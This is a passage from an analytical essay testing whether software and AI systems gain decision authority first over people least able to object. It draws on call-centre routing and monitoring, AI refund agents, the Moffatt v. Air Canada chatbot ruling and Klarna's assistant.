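# Which settings will first give autonomous AI systems real decision authority

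## The question, its terms and a way to test it

Autonomous AI systems are programs that carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. Some make decisions about people, such as stopping a benefit payment, suspending a driver's account or refusing an insurance claim. A system has decision authority when its output takes effect on someone without a person first approving it. The organisation that uses a system, its deployer, sets how much the system may decide. Fairly crude software has decided alone for years in some settings, while much better software still only advises in others.

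One hypothesis is that autonomous AI gets decision authority first where the people affected by its decisions have the least power to object, meaning the least ability to stop a decision or a system, to leave, to contest the decision or to impose consequences on those responsible. If this is right, it helps forecast where more capable AI will get authority next, and it suggests that early failures will happen where few outsiders are looking. But settings such as warehouses and hospitals differ in many ways besides how much power the affected people have, so the hypothesis needs exact terms and a test it could fail.

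### Where the idea comes from

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, used the idea's best-known phrase, "low rights environments", in a 2014 article on surveillance for The American Prospect. She argued that governments and their contractors design and test the most sweeping surveillance tools where people have low expectations of political accountability and transparency: in poor communities, repressive social programmes, dictatorships, and military and intelligence operations. Eubanks credits the insight to a young mother on welfare whose caseworker routinely looked at her benefit card's purchase records. The woman warned Eubanks that everyone else was next.

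*Automating Inequality* (2018) extended the argument from surveillance to decisions. In its introduction, published by the Milwaukee Independent, Eubanks forecasts that systems first designed for the poor will eventually reach everyone. The evidence comes from three American systems. Indiana's 2006 welfare modernisation took applications online, verified incomes and set benefit levels. A Los Angeles registry, piloted in 2013, matched homeless people to housing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model launched in August 2016 gave risk scores to child-abuse hotline staff, who decided whether to open an investigation. Eubanks conducted 105 interviews over three years, and the accounts of harm are detailed. But all three systems deal mainly with poor people, so they cannot show that the poor got such systems before anyone else. The systems also differ considerably in how much they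 decide, since the Allegheny score only informs a human choice.

A story about Eubanks's own household complicates the forecast. In 2015 her partner needed surgery after a street attack, and their insurer denied more than $62,000 in claims. Eubanks suspected that a fraud-detection algorithm was responsible, but she never found out. If she was right, such systems had already reached professional families with good insurance. Her family differed in how the problem was fixed. Her employer's human resources staff stepped in and the insurer restored the coverage within days, although correcting the individual claims took a year.

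Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, turned the idea into a sequence he calls the "shitty technology adoption curve". In a note on his short story *Affordances* (2019), he described bad technologies that their owners first impose on poor and powerless people, then refine and normalise until they can spread them to everyone else. *The Shitty Tech Adoption Curve Has a Business Model* (2023) lists the first targets as prisoners, migrants, children, mental patients and benefits recipients. Doctorow gives his reasoning most fully in *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers* (2025). He argues that rich people get results when they complain, so a deployer starts with people whose complaints are ignored. It fixes the tool's faults while using it on them, then moves up the social scale as the public gets used to it. By his account, Amazon's programmers escape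 the treatment of its warehouse workers only because they are scarce, and will lose that protection once they are easy to replace.

Doctorow offers examples but no test, and some of his examples conflate the spread of a device with the spread of the power behind it. He writes that twenty years ago a person who ate dinner under a camera was probably in a top-security prison, whereas today it is someone who bought a home-automation system. But the homeowner chose the camera and can unplug it, so the camera has spread to more privileged people without the power a prison has over its inmates.

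Weak groups can fare badly under human decision-makers as well as under software. Stop-and-frisk, for example, is carried out by police officers, and according to a report from The Century Foundation, an American think tank, such blunt tools of surveillance are conspicuous in the lives of "those least empowered to object". To support the hypothesis, the evidence must therefore show that weak groups become subject to software decisions, or lose human decision-makers, sooner than others do, and not only that they fare badly under software.

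### Four steps of decision authority

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do alone. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents that organisations build for themselves, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. ARC uses a newer five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), which is based on whether the agent's user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request. If a manager asks a system which workers to dismiss, the manager is the user, and the scale does not account for the workers' role.

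A scale for the present question has to start from the affected person. Four steps are enough, and a decision to stop someone's benefit payment can illustrate all of them:

1. The system advises. A caseworker sees a score or a recommendation and makes the decision.
2. The system sets a default. It fills in the decision, and a caseworker can override it before it takes effect.
3. The system acts subject to appeal. It stops the payment, and a person examines the case only if the claimant asks.
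4. The system acts with no practical appeal. It stops the payment, and the claimant has nobody to ask, or gets no answer in time for it to matter.

Decision authority clearly exists once the system acts. Defaults are the borderline case. A caseworker still holds the right to decide if a decision goes out only after they sign it, but if it goes out unless they step in, the system already has decision authority over every file that nobody opens. The word "practical" also matters, because an appeal that takes a year is of little use to a claimant whose rent is due next week.

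None of these steps requires advanced AI. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so developers can make a strong agent ask permission before each action or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. Old rule-based programs are therefore evidence of who gives authority to software and over whom, even where they provide little evidence of how a modern agent would use it.

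### Formal and effective authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real or effective authority, actual control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate have to pick one of several projects. Each must put in effort to find out which project suits them best, and the superior succeeds with probability x and the subordinate with probability y. The superior picks her favourite if she knows it. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because some projects are disastrous and a blind choice would be worse than a slightly self-interested recommendation. The subordinate therefore has effective authority with probability (1 − x)y.

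The superior could be a human reviewer and the subordinate a piece of software. If the reviewer has time to study one file in ten and the software always has a recommendation, then x = 0.1 and y = 1, and the software effectively decides 90% of the cases although the reviewer signs all of them. This can happen even if the reviewer is diligent. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift effective authority to the subordinate, and both are common in offices that process claims.

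In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to an employer who must give the final say either to an employee or to an AI. The employee makes less effort when the AI has the final say, and even less as the AI improves, a temptation they compare to falling asleep at the wheel. They also found a motive for automation that is unrelated to the people affected by the firm's decisions. If the employee's interests differ enough from the employer's, the employer does best to give even an imperfect AI the final say, so a firm may automate because it distrusts its own managers.

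*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs, and concludes that such a system can acquire real authority even while managers keep the sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a usable standard for a real approval. The person approving must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise the approval may become a formality, and the person may be blamed for outcomes they couldn't control. The time reviewers spend on each case and the share of recommendations they reject are therefore better evidence of who holds real authority than an organisation chart.

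Aghion and Tirole also predict that a superior will give away outright the decisions that matter much less to her than to the subordinate. Their model does not include the people subject to those decisions. When an agency stops a benefit, a family can lose its home while the agency's budget barely changes. The agency decides what to delegate based on its own stake, so the family's loss affects that choice only if the family can put pressure on the agency.

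### Power to object

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A bank's customer can usually do both, but a prisoner cannot leave, and his complaints mainly reach the people who hold him.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers moved their goods to trucks. The railways lost the people most likely to press for improvement, and service stayed poor. Something similar could happen with an automated public service if better-off users can pay for a private one with human staff. The average user might look reasonably powerful in a survey, while those who depend on the service can't afford to leave and have no influential fellow users to complain for them.

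The account should also include legal vetoes and the difficulty of appealing. A legal veto is the power to stop a system before it affects anyone. In some countries, a works council elected by a workplace's employees can block certain changes, and a regulator may refuse to license a product. A formal right to appeal can be worth little if it is too hard to use. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, reviewed reports that American state governments had failed to tell people about automated decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal. Those people had grounds to sue, but the expense, the time required and ignorance of their rights could stop them. *Conceptualising Contestability* also cites a survey of 519 social media users, which found that some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had difficulty, often because they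 had no instructions on how to begin.

European law gives a firmer right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception for consent or a contract applies, they may still demand human intervention and contest the result. Because the article says "solely", a deployer has a reason to keep a person in the process and argue that the article does not apply, even if that person approves everything.

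### When dropping human review pays

A simple model connects power to object with the deployer's choice. It is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate. Human review means that a person examines a decision before it takes effect. Let r be the cost of that review per decision, and e the extra errors per decision that occur without it. Each error costs the deployer D directly. An affected person objects successfully with probability q, and each upheld objection costs the deployer L in compensation, staff time, legal fees and bad publicity. Dropping review pays when

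r > e(D + qL)

Take a review cost of $4, an extra error rate of 5% and a cost of $500 per upheld objection.

| Deployer's own loss per error (D) | Chance of a successful objection (q) | Expected cost per decision without review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $0.50 | Drop review |
| $0 | 60% | $15.00 | Keep review |
| $100 | 2% | $5.50 | Keep review |
| $100 | 60% | $20.00 | Keep review |

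When D is zero, software with the same error rate decides alone for the weak group but needs a human check for the strong one, with the switch at q = 16%. For people who succeed only 2% of the time, the extra error rate would have to reach 40% before review became worthwhile. Harm to the affected person enters the formula only to the extent that it raises q or L.

In the $100 rows, by contrast, errors hurt the deployer directly, so review pays even when almost nobody can object. A loss of just over $70 per error is enough. A prison that releases the wrong person or a shop that ships the wrong goods has its own reasons to check. But D can also be negative, as when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and keeps the money. With D at −$50 and q at 2%, the right side of the inequality is −$2, and the deployer would gain from dropping review even if review were free.

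The chance of a successful objection, q, is the product of several other chances. If half of those wrongly affected learn what happened, a tenth of these appeal and 40% of the appeals succeed, q is 2%. A deployer can lower q by sending vague notices or hiding the appeal form, so people may look powerless because of how the system works. A fair test therefore has to measure the power they had before the system was introduced.

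The model treats objections as separate events, but one lawsuit can overturn thousands of decisions at once and leave the deployer with a large bill years later. It also omits legal vetoes, which would make the cost calculation irrelevant, and assumes the deployer considers only costs. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives that last assumption some support with a model in which people delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

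### Three versions of the hypothesis, and its rivals

"Authority comes first where people are weak" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one may not support the others.

The arrival version is that weak power predicts where systems appear first. Eubanks and Doctorow claim this, and early systems aimed at well-placed people would count against it. The review version is that weak power predicts where deployers drop human review first, regardless of who got the software first. The cost model bears on this version, and the best evidence would be similar software that decides alone for one group while a person checks its decisions for another. The duration version is that weak power predicts where failures last longest. It is measured by detection delay, the time from a system's first wrongful decisions to public or official recognition that it is failing. Eubanks's insurance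 story fits this version much better than the arrival version.

Each version has to compete with duller explanations:

- Cost: authority goes where human review is expensive compared with what each decision is worth.
- Volume: a fixed cost of building the software pays off only over many similar decisions. At a net saving of $3.50 per decision, as in the model's first row, a $700,000 system needs 200,000 decisions to break even.
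- Data: authority goes where the work already leaves detailed digital records.
- Ease of checking: authority goes where a quick test shows whether an output is right, as when a program either passes its tests or fails them.
- Reversibility: authority goes where the deployer can undo a mistake cheaply.
- Legal barriers: authority goes where no law reserves the decision for a person or requires official approval of the system.

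These predictors are often found where people have little power. Low-paid work tends to be standardised, plentiful and closely recorded, so cost, volume and data all predict the same workplaces that Doctorow would pick. Another example of such a workplace therefore does little to show which explanation is right. Settings where the explanations predict different outcomes are more informative, for instance where people with strong legal protection face decisions that software makes cheaply and that anyone can check.

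### Choosing the cases

Relying on well-known scandals would be the easiest way to assemble evidence but would bias the test. Suppose that software takes decision authority over 20 weak groups and 20 strong ones, and fails badly in five settings of each kind. Suppose journalists treat harm to vulnerable people as the bigger story, and report four of the five failures among the weak but only one among the strong. A collection of scandals would then show a ratio of four to one, although deployers had treated the two groups alike. Such a collection would also tend to miss banks' card-fraud systems, which block payments by rich and poor customers within seconds, without a person approving each block. These systems rarely make the news because a text message can usually lift the block.

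Scandals distort the duration version in a different way, because a sample of scandals leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. If those failures mostly affect the weakest groups, the recorded delays will understate the true delays for the people the hypothesis is about.

A fairer sample includes strong groups and uneventful deployments alongside the disasters. The eight cases are call-centre workers, people who phone customer service, warehouse workers, drivers and couriers, people subject to automated benefit debts or exam grades, prisoners seeking parole, patients, and software developers. Developers can complain effectively and change jobs, so giving software authority early in their work counts against the arrival version. Patients can be compared across two settings, because software both refuses them insurance coverage and reads their medical images. Their power to object is roughly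 the same in both, so if insurers and hospitals give software very different amounts of authority, much of the difference must come from something else, such as the law or the deployer's own losses from an error.

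## Call-centre workers: routing, timing and monitoring by software

Call-centre employees, usually called agents, deal with an organisation's customers by phone and increasingly by email and chat. Software has directed their work for decades. Call centres are useful for testing the hypothesis because they are alike in many ways across countries, while their workers' legal rights differ greatly. Doellgast (2008), in *Collective Bargaining and High-Involvement Management in Comparative Perspective*, pointed out that call centres around the world had adopted much the same systems for distributing calls and measuring productivity. They also faced similar cost pressures, and their workers typically had little bargaining power. If call centres in different countries use the same software in different ways, legal rights are therefore a more plausible reason than they would be for a difference between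 a warehouse and a hospital.

### Routing calls and filling shifts

In a small office, a supervisor or switchboard operator can choose who takes the next call. Automatic call distribution, which spread from the 1970s, gave that choice to a machine. The system holds incoming calls in a queue, tracks which agents are free, and connects the next caller to one of them. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described how this worked for directory-assistance operators, who looked up phone numbers for callers. The computer timed each call and sent the next one as soon as the line was free.

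Software that routes calls has decision authority, since an operator who thinks a call should have gone to a colleague can say so only after answering it. Each assignment matters little, but together they set the pace of the work and determine when an operator gets a pause, which supervisors used to control.

Routing has since become more selective. For *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (2023), Wolfie Christl, a researcher at Cracked Labs in Vienna, studied several thousand pages of documentation for call-centre software, mainly from the American company Genesys. By its own count, Genesys has 4,000 customers who use its cloud system to manage 720,000 workers. Christl explains that the simpler version of routing matches each call to an agent with the right skills, such as a language. In the more advanced version, a manager picks a target, such as a shorter average call,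 and the software makes every assignment. A statistical model uses past data on agents, customers and calls to predict how each available agent would affect the target, and the highest-ranked agent gets the call. A second rule can override the ranking if lower-ranked agents have been idle for too long.

The same package draws up shifts. Managers enter rules on working hours and days off, and an algorithm fits agents' hours and breaks to the expected number of calls, using as few paid hours as it can. It can move breaks and change shift lengths on the day. By default, the software drops a paid break that clashes with a training session. If an unpaid break clashes, it tries to move the break and warns the manager if it can't, although a setting can hide these warnings. It also accepts rules that allow a 168-hour working week, so any limit on hours has to come from the law, a contract or the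 manager. The software decides the shifts unless a manager examines the schedule before agents have to work it, in which case it only proposes them. Christl warns that although the documentation shows what employers can do with these systems, how they actually use them remains unclear.

Call routing is weak evidence for the arrival version of the hypothesis, in which software comes first to people with weak power. American telephone companies automated unionised call centres. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace*, a history dissertation on AT&T and Bell Atlantic between 1965 and 2005, describes a mostly female workforce that fought the effects through the Communications Workers of America (CWA). An article in Social Policy adds that managers there used call distribution and staffing software to tighten their control over the pace of work. The union did not keep the systems out. German call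 centres with strong worker representation also distribute calls by machine. Three features of the calls explain this better than weak power does: there are a great many of them, they already pass through electronic equipment, and an agent can transfer a misrouted caller within a minute.

### Timing and listening in the 1980s

Equipment that distributes calls can also time them. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that American employers were evaluating around 6 million office workers at least partly on computer statistics, such as the number of keystrokes or the time per transaction. Employers collected similar figures on many more people but did not yet use them for evaluation. *Privacy, Monitoring, and New Technology* (National Academy of Arbitrators, 1988) mentions airline reservation agents whose employer timed every call to the second and also timed their breaks and the gaps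 between calls.

At this stage people still judged the work that the software measured. Human supervisors had to listen to calls themselves, a practice the industry called service observation, though by then they could do it silently. A supervisor at United Airlines heard a reservations agent, Mary Williams, swearing between calls and threatened to discipline her. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What are the limits on electronic monitoring of workers' behavior?*, Williams said she would complain to the American Civil Liberties Union, and the supervisor offered to tear up her file if she dropped the matter. Williams had no right to stop the monitoring, but her objection could have some effect because the supervisor was free to back down.

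Workers had little formal protection. The Office of Technology Assessment found that no American law required monitoring to be fair or employers to consult workers about their performance standards. Workers had these protections only if a union contract provided them, and unions represented less than 20% of office staff. Even union contracts often treated the choice of technology and the measurement of productivity as "management rights".

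Employers in Norway, Sweden and West Germany, where workers had more say, generally measured groups rather than individuals. Swedish employers sometimes monitored individuals if the union agreed that the need was overwhelming, and occasionally monitored individual temporary workers who had no union. The hypothesis predicts these exceptions, and national habits are unlikely to explain differences within one country. But national habits may explain other cases, such as Japan, where employers also avoided monitoring individuals and an executive said that it would offend managers as much as workers.

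Most of the Americans whom employers monitored by computer did clerical or other repetitive jobs, partly because that work is easy to count. The Office of Technology Assessment expected monitoring to spread to every level of the organisation as more work moved onto computers. Doctorow also forecasts that bad technology climbs the social scale, but his reason is that people get used to it. In the Office's forecast, senior staff would lose their protection because their work had become countable.

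### Scoring every call

A supervisor can listen to only a small sample of calls. Speech analysis removes that limit. The software records a conversation, transcribes it and searches the text for words and phrases. Christl gives examples from the Genesys documentation. A manager can check whether an agent used the required greeting, or have the system look for phrases such as "calm down" and "I just work here". Another function gives positive points to words like "perfect" and negative points to words like "unacceptable", then totals them. In a sample report on a call of about three and a half minutes, the customer's words scored −30 and the agent's scored +27. The whole call scored −3, even though the agent had apparently done quite well with an unhappy customer.

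Such a score is advice as long as a manager decides what to do about it. But Aghion and Tirole's point about overloaded superiors applies here too. Suppose a supervisor is responsible for 900 calls a day and can listen to nine. If the software picks the nine with the worst scores, the supervisor judges only those, and nobody hears the other 891. The software then has effective authority over which workers are scrutinised, though the supervisor still decides what happens to them.

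Some systems also prompt the agent during the call. *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, submitted to US senators in 2023 by the CWA's secretary-treasurer, Salaam, names three such products, Cogito, CallMiner and XSell HiPER. Their makers say they measure tone of voice, speaking pace and whether the agent follows the script, among other things. The products coach the agent and alert managers during the call. Their prompts are also formally advice, but union members reported that the scripts often recommended wrong solutions, some of them against company policy, and that agents could be disciplined for following them. Ignoring a prompt may also get agents into trouble by lowering their score.

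Salaam also reported results from a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 CWA call-centre members, which the union ran with Cornell and McMaster universities. Majorities said their workplaces used AI tools for routine tasks and for management functions such as scheduling, training and evaluation. Most said automated feedback worsened their stress, but tools that helped agents find product information or learn were associated with higher job satisfaction. The union published these figures while arguing for stronger bargaining rights. It surveyed only its own members, so the results cannot show whether agents without a union fare worse.

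Interviews give a better idea of what happens to workers who score badly. Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 workers in 2022 and early 2023, at the telecoms company BT in the United Kingdom and at the outsourcing firm Teleperformance in the United Kingdom and Greece. A BT agent said his score for keeping to the schedule fell if he started a break at 10:01 instead of 10:00, or if a call he could not end ran over. At Teleperformance in Greece, bonuses depended on automatic statistics and two evaluations a week. A BT employee recalled an older colleague who listened carefully to customers, took too long by the company's measures and was "managed out".

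People, not the software, decided to get rid of that colleague, and the interviewees mostly saw it that way. They objected to the monitoring but tended to blame managers and the business model more than the software. Many of the interviewees at BT belonged to a union, partly because the researchers found some of them through union contacts, but the company evidently still timed them to the minute.

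The most worrying recent use of call analysis also leaves the final decision with a manager. Sean O'Brady of McMaster University, who studies call-centre unions, described it in an interview for *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026). He said that a manager seeking to dismiss an agent used to bring up one bad call, and the union could reply that the agent had lacked training or had good figures for the year. Now a manager who wants to be rid of someone, perhaps for complaining about conditions or taking a lot of leave, can search transcripts made by a language model and collect every mistake. Even the best agents make some. According to O'Brady, arbitrators, who rule on disputed dismissals, often accept this evidence without realising that the manager singled the person out. Using transcripts this way weakens the agent's right to appeal.

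### The survey of 1,734 call centres

The best evidence on whether power to object affects monitoring comes from the Global Call Center Project, an international group of researchers who put similar questions to managers in many countries. *The Effects of National Institutions and Collective Bargaining Arrangements on Job Quality* (Doellgast, Holtgrewe and Deery, 2009) uses the project's data on 1,734 call centres in eight countries. Its measure of monitoring, based on managers' answers about their own centres, covers how closely agents were watched rather than how much software was allowed to decide, so it bears on decision authority only indirectly.

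Centres with a works council monitored their agents less than those without one, but in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, centres with a union monitored about as much as those without one. Outsourced centres, which handle calls for other companies, monitored more than in-house ones. Accounting for outsourcing weakened the link between works councils and lower monitoring.

The difference between works councils and unions probably has to do with their legal powers. A German works council can veto electronic monitoring, hiring, firing, overtime and performance-related pay, as Doellgast explained in her 2008 article. An American union has to negotiate any limit on monitoring, often under a contract that leaves decisions about technology to management. It may win better pay for its members and still be unable to stop a new system. Union membership is therefore a poor measure of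 workers' power over software, and it is better to ask whether anyone can block a system before the employer switches it on.

The weaker link after controlling for outsourcing needs some explanation. Take 100 imaginary call centres with these average monitoring scores:

| | With a works council | Without a works council |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | 40 centres, score 40 | 10 centres, score 45 |
| Outsourced | 10 centres, score 60 | 40 centres, score 65 |

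Across all 100 centres, those with a works council average 44 and those without average 61, a gap of 17 points. When in-house and outsourced centres are considered separately, the gap within each group is only 5 points. The other 12 points arise because outsourced centres monitor more and rarely have a works council.

How much credit the works councils deserve depends on why companies outsource. If they do it only to save money, and their contractors monitor heavily because clients pay for quick calls, the smaller gap is the fairer estimate. But some companies may outsource partly to escape a works council. In that case the councils protect in-house staff but also push work towards contractors' staff, who lack that protection, and the smaller gap leaves out this shift. Under both explanations the most heavily monitored workers have little representation, but only under the second is weak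 representation one of the causes.

A survey that looks at each centre only once cannot show whether works councils reduce monitoring. Employers who already trusted their staff may have resisted a works council less. Agents who handle complicated questions may need more freedom and also stay long enough to elect one. Works councils also exist only in some countries, where managers may have other reasons to monitor less. A stronger study would follow the same centres before and after they gained a council, or compare similar centres before and after a change in the law.

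### Matched companies, and two ways to block a system

Case studies can at least show the order of events. Doellgast (2010), in *Collective Voice under Decentralized Bargaining*, compared four matched cases from the telecommunications industry, two American and two German. The American centres divided work narrowly and relied on tight discipline and individual incentives, while the German ones gave agents broader skills and more discretion. The German works councils had used their rights to limit monitoring and press for better training while American managers were standardising similar jobs. This makes it harder to argue that the German companies would have behaved this way anyway, although four cases from one industry can't show how common the pattern is.

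A later comparison suggests that unions can matter in North America too. O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic (2025) studied how telecoms call centres in Canada, the United States and Germany managed people working from home. Employers monitored less intensively and disciplined workers less where workers had a strong collective voice, especially if the law or other institutions supported them. This appears to conflict with the 2009 result for unions, possibly because the average unionised call centre has a weak contract while some telecoms unions have won unusually good ones. According to Salaam, CWA contracts require notice of monitoring, reduce the amount of it and reserve the results for coaching. O'Brady mentions one agreement that forbids keyword searches of calls. But in a survey reported in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from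 automated management and surveillance* (2026), 62% of American union members across industries reported no provision on automated management, or did not know of one.

Working from home may also have weakened unions in a way that membership figures don't show, because members who are afraid to file a grievance have little more power to object than workers without a union. *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work*, which draws on interviews, focus groups and a survey of American and Canadian agents, found that employers could use workers' preference for staying at home as leverage over them. O'Brady said that workers filed fewer grievances because they feared losing the arrangement.

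Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared call centres at similar telecoms firms in Germany and Norway. In the German firm, the works council negotiated rules for new technology in general. Greco (2023) reported in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* that management had to consult the council before buying a system and set out its digitalisation plans for the next two years. With this legal right, the council could object before a system had affected anyone.

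At the Norwegian firm, management introduced AI-based software that increased surveillance, along with a system that recorded workers' screens. The union objected and, when talks failed, took the case to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. The authority ruled that the monitoring system broke the law, and management resumed negotiations. This is the clearest evidence from call centres that a right can change how an employer uses software, because the system was already in place and the ruling came from outside the company. The case also marks a change from the 1980s, when the Office of Technology Assessment found that European data privacy laws did little to limit monitoring.

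The German right is stronger than the Norwegian protection, but it covers only workers who have a works council, and Doellgast noted in 2008 that just 16% of German firms had one. A company can also move calls to a contractor without a works council and lose little control over the work. The largest Italian telecoms company, for instance, used Genesys software to manage 2,800 of its own agents and 1,000 outsourced ones. Norwegian workers had to go through a regulator after the system was in use, which is slower. But Norway's data protection law covers all workers, so an employer cannot avoid it by sending calls to a non-union firm in the country.

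## Customer service: software that decides for the caller

Customers who contact a call centre can usually take their business elsewhere, a power that its workers often lack. A shopper can change retailers in minutes, although changing banks is more trouble and a traveller who has already paid for a ticket has little choice. If software first gets authority over people who have little power to object, we would expect companies to be slow to let it decide for customers. Yet some companies already let AI agents grant or refuse refunds without a person's approval, at least for small sums.

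### Answering, routing and deciding

Automated phone service began with machines that answered questions. From 1964, IBM sold equipment that let callers query a mainframe computer from a touch-tone phone and hear a spoken reply. With later phone menus, callers pressed a key or said a word to hear an account balance or reach a department. Banks also let customers make payments and transfers this way, but the software only carried out their requests, under fixed rules.

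Customer service software can answer questions, route customers, or make decisions. Routing determines whether and how soon a customer reaches a person. Software makes a decision when it settles a request the company could refuse, such as a refund or a late cancellation, or closes a customer's account. An agent built on a language model can do all three in one conversation. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a case study of the Swedish payments company, describes an assistant that answers questions and manages refunds and returns.

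Routing controls access to an appeal, so it matters more than it may appear to. When the software wrongly refuses a customer's request, an employee can correct the decision if the software transfers the customer to one. If it doesn't, and the company publishes no other way to reach an employee, the customer has no practical way to appeal.

### What agents may refund on their own

Companies already use AI agents to process refunds, according to the law firm Wiggin in *AI Agents and Consumer Law*. Intercom's Fin, for example, can look up an order, check whether the return is within the deadline, and issue the refund or cancel the order during the conversation. The retailer can write the eligibility rules as fixed code, so the language model doesn't have to determine who qualifies.

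A person approves a refund only if the company sets the system up that way. Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes an optional step that pauses Fin while an employee considers a high-stakes or sensitive request. DeepL offers a similar pause in an agent that cancels subscriptions and calculates what the customer is owed. The payments company Stripe explains in *Set up two-party approvals* how a business can require approval for refunds above an amount it chooses.

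Suppliers and developers suggest letting agents refund only small amounts. Simba Voice's *How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns* recommends a limit of $50 for ordinary returns and $100 for shipping problems that are clearly the company's fault, with a person handling anything larger. A developer building an agent for online shops proposed a higher limit of about $200 in a forum post titled *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*. These figures are one supplier's advice and one developer's plan, so they give an idea of what people in the trade consider reasonable, but not of what large retailers allow.

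Refund limits are older than AI agents. Microsoft's *Approve check and credit card refunds* describes how call centres using Dynamics AX 2012 R3, business software released in 2014, could set the amount above which refunds needed manual approval. An AI agent with a $50 limit therefore has roughly the authority a company might give a new employee.

Controls like Stripe's and Microsoft's apply only to outgoing money. If an agent wrongly grants a large refund, an employee reviews it because the payment exceeds the limit, but a wrongly refused refund gets no such review because there is no payment to approve. Simba Voice's instructions handle large requests better because the agent must transfer them without promising anything, but a customer wrongly refused $40 would still get no review. A payment cap would also miss a wrongly closed account.

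The company's own losses explain this pattern better than the customer's power does. The company loses money on an unjustified refund but saves money on an unjustified refusal, unless the customer complains or leaves. A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total loss. An agent that wrongly approved 2,000 refunds of $40 would cost the company $80,000 without an employee seeing any of them. This is presumably why the developer on the forum also wanted the agent to pause after a run of errors.

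The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, expects more than a cap. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, and a breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA wants a human "in the loop", but for refunds it describes regular reviews of the agent's exchanges with customers rather than approval of each decision, so the agent still has decision authority. The reviews could at least uncover wrongful refusals, since the reviewer reads whole conversations.

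### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In the best-known legal case about a customer-service chatbot, the chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot there, the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

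Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

Moffatt, without a lawyer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the right information was available elsewhere on its site, and relied on contract terms that it never gave to the tribunal. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate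 legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate and awarded the difference, $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

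Employees made the decision that Moffatt challenged, and the chatbot had no power to grant or refuse the refund. But if a company has to honour what its chatbot promises, the chatbot comes close to deciding when it answers a customer. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, but the CMA has since taken much the same view of companies' responsibility for AI agents in Britain.

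The case also shows how little a company risks from any one objection. Moffatt needed a screenshot, months of emails and a tribunal claim to recover $812.02, fifteen months after buying the first ticket. Moffatt knew something was wrong because the chatbot and the employees disagreed. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no discount exists, the customer may pay the full fare and never find out.

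### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced its AI assistant in 2024. In promotional material, OpenAI, which supplied the technology, reported that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. OpenAI also reported that the time taken to resolve customers' problems fell from 11 minutes to less than 2, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

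They also don't show how much the assistant decided. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes a test in which the technology writer Gergely Orosz found that the assistant recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. He compared it to a filter in front of customer support.

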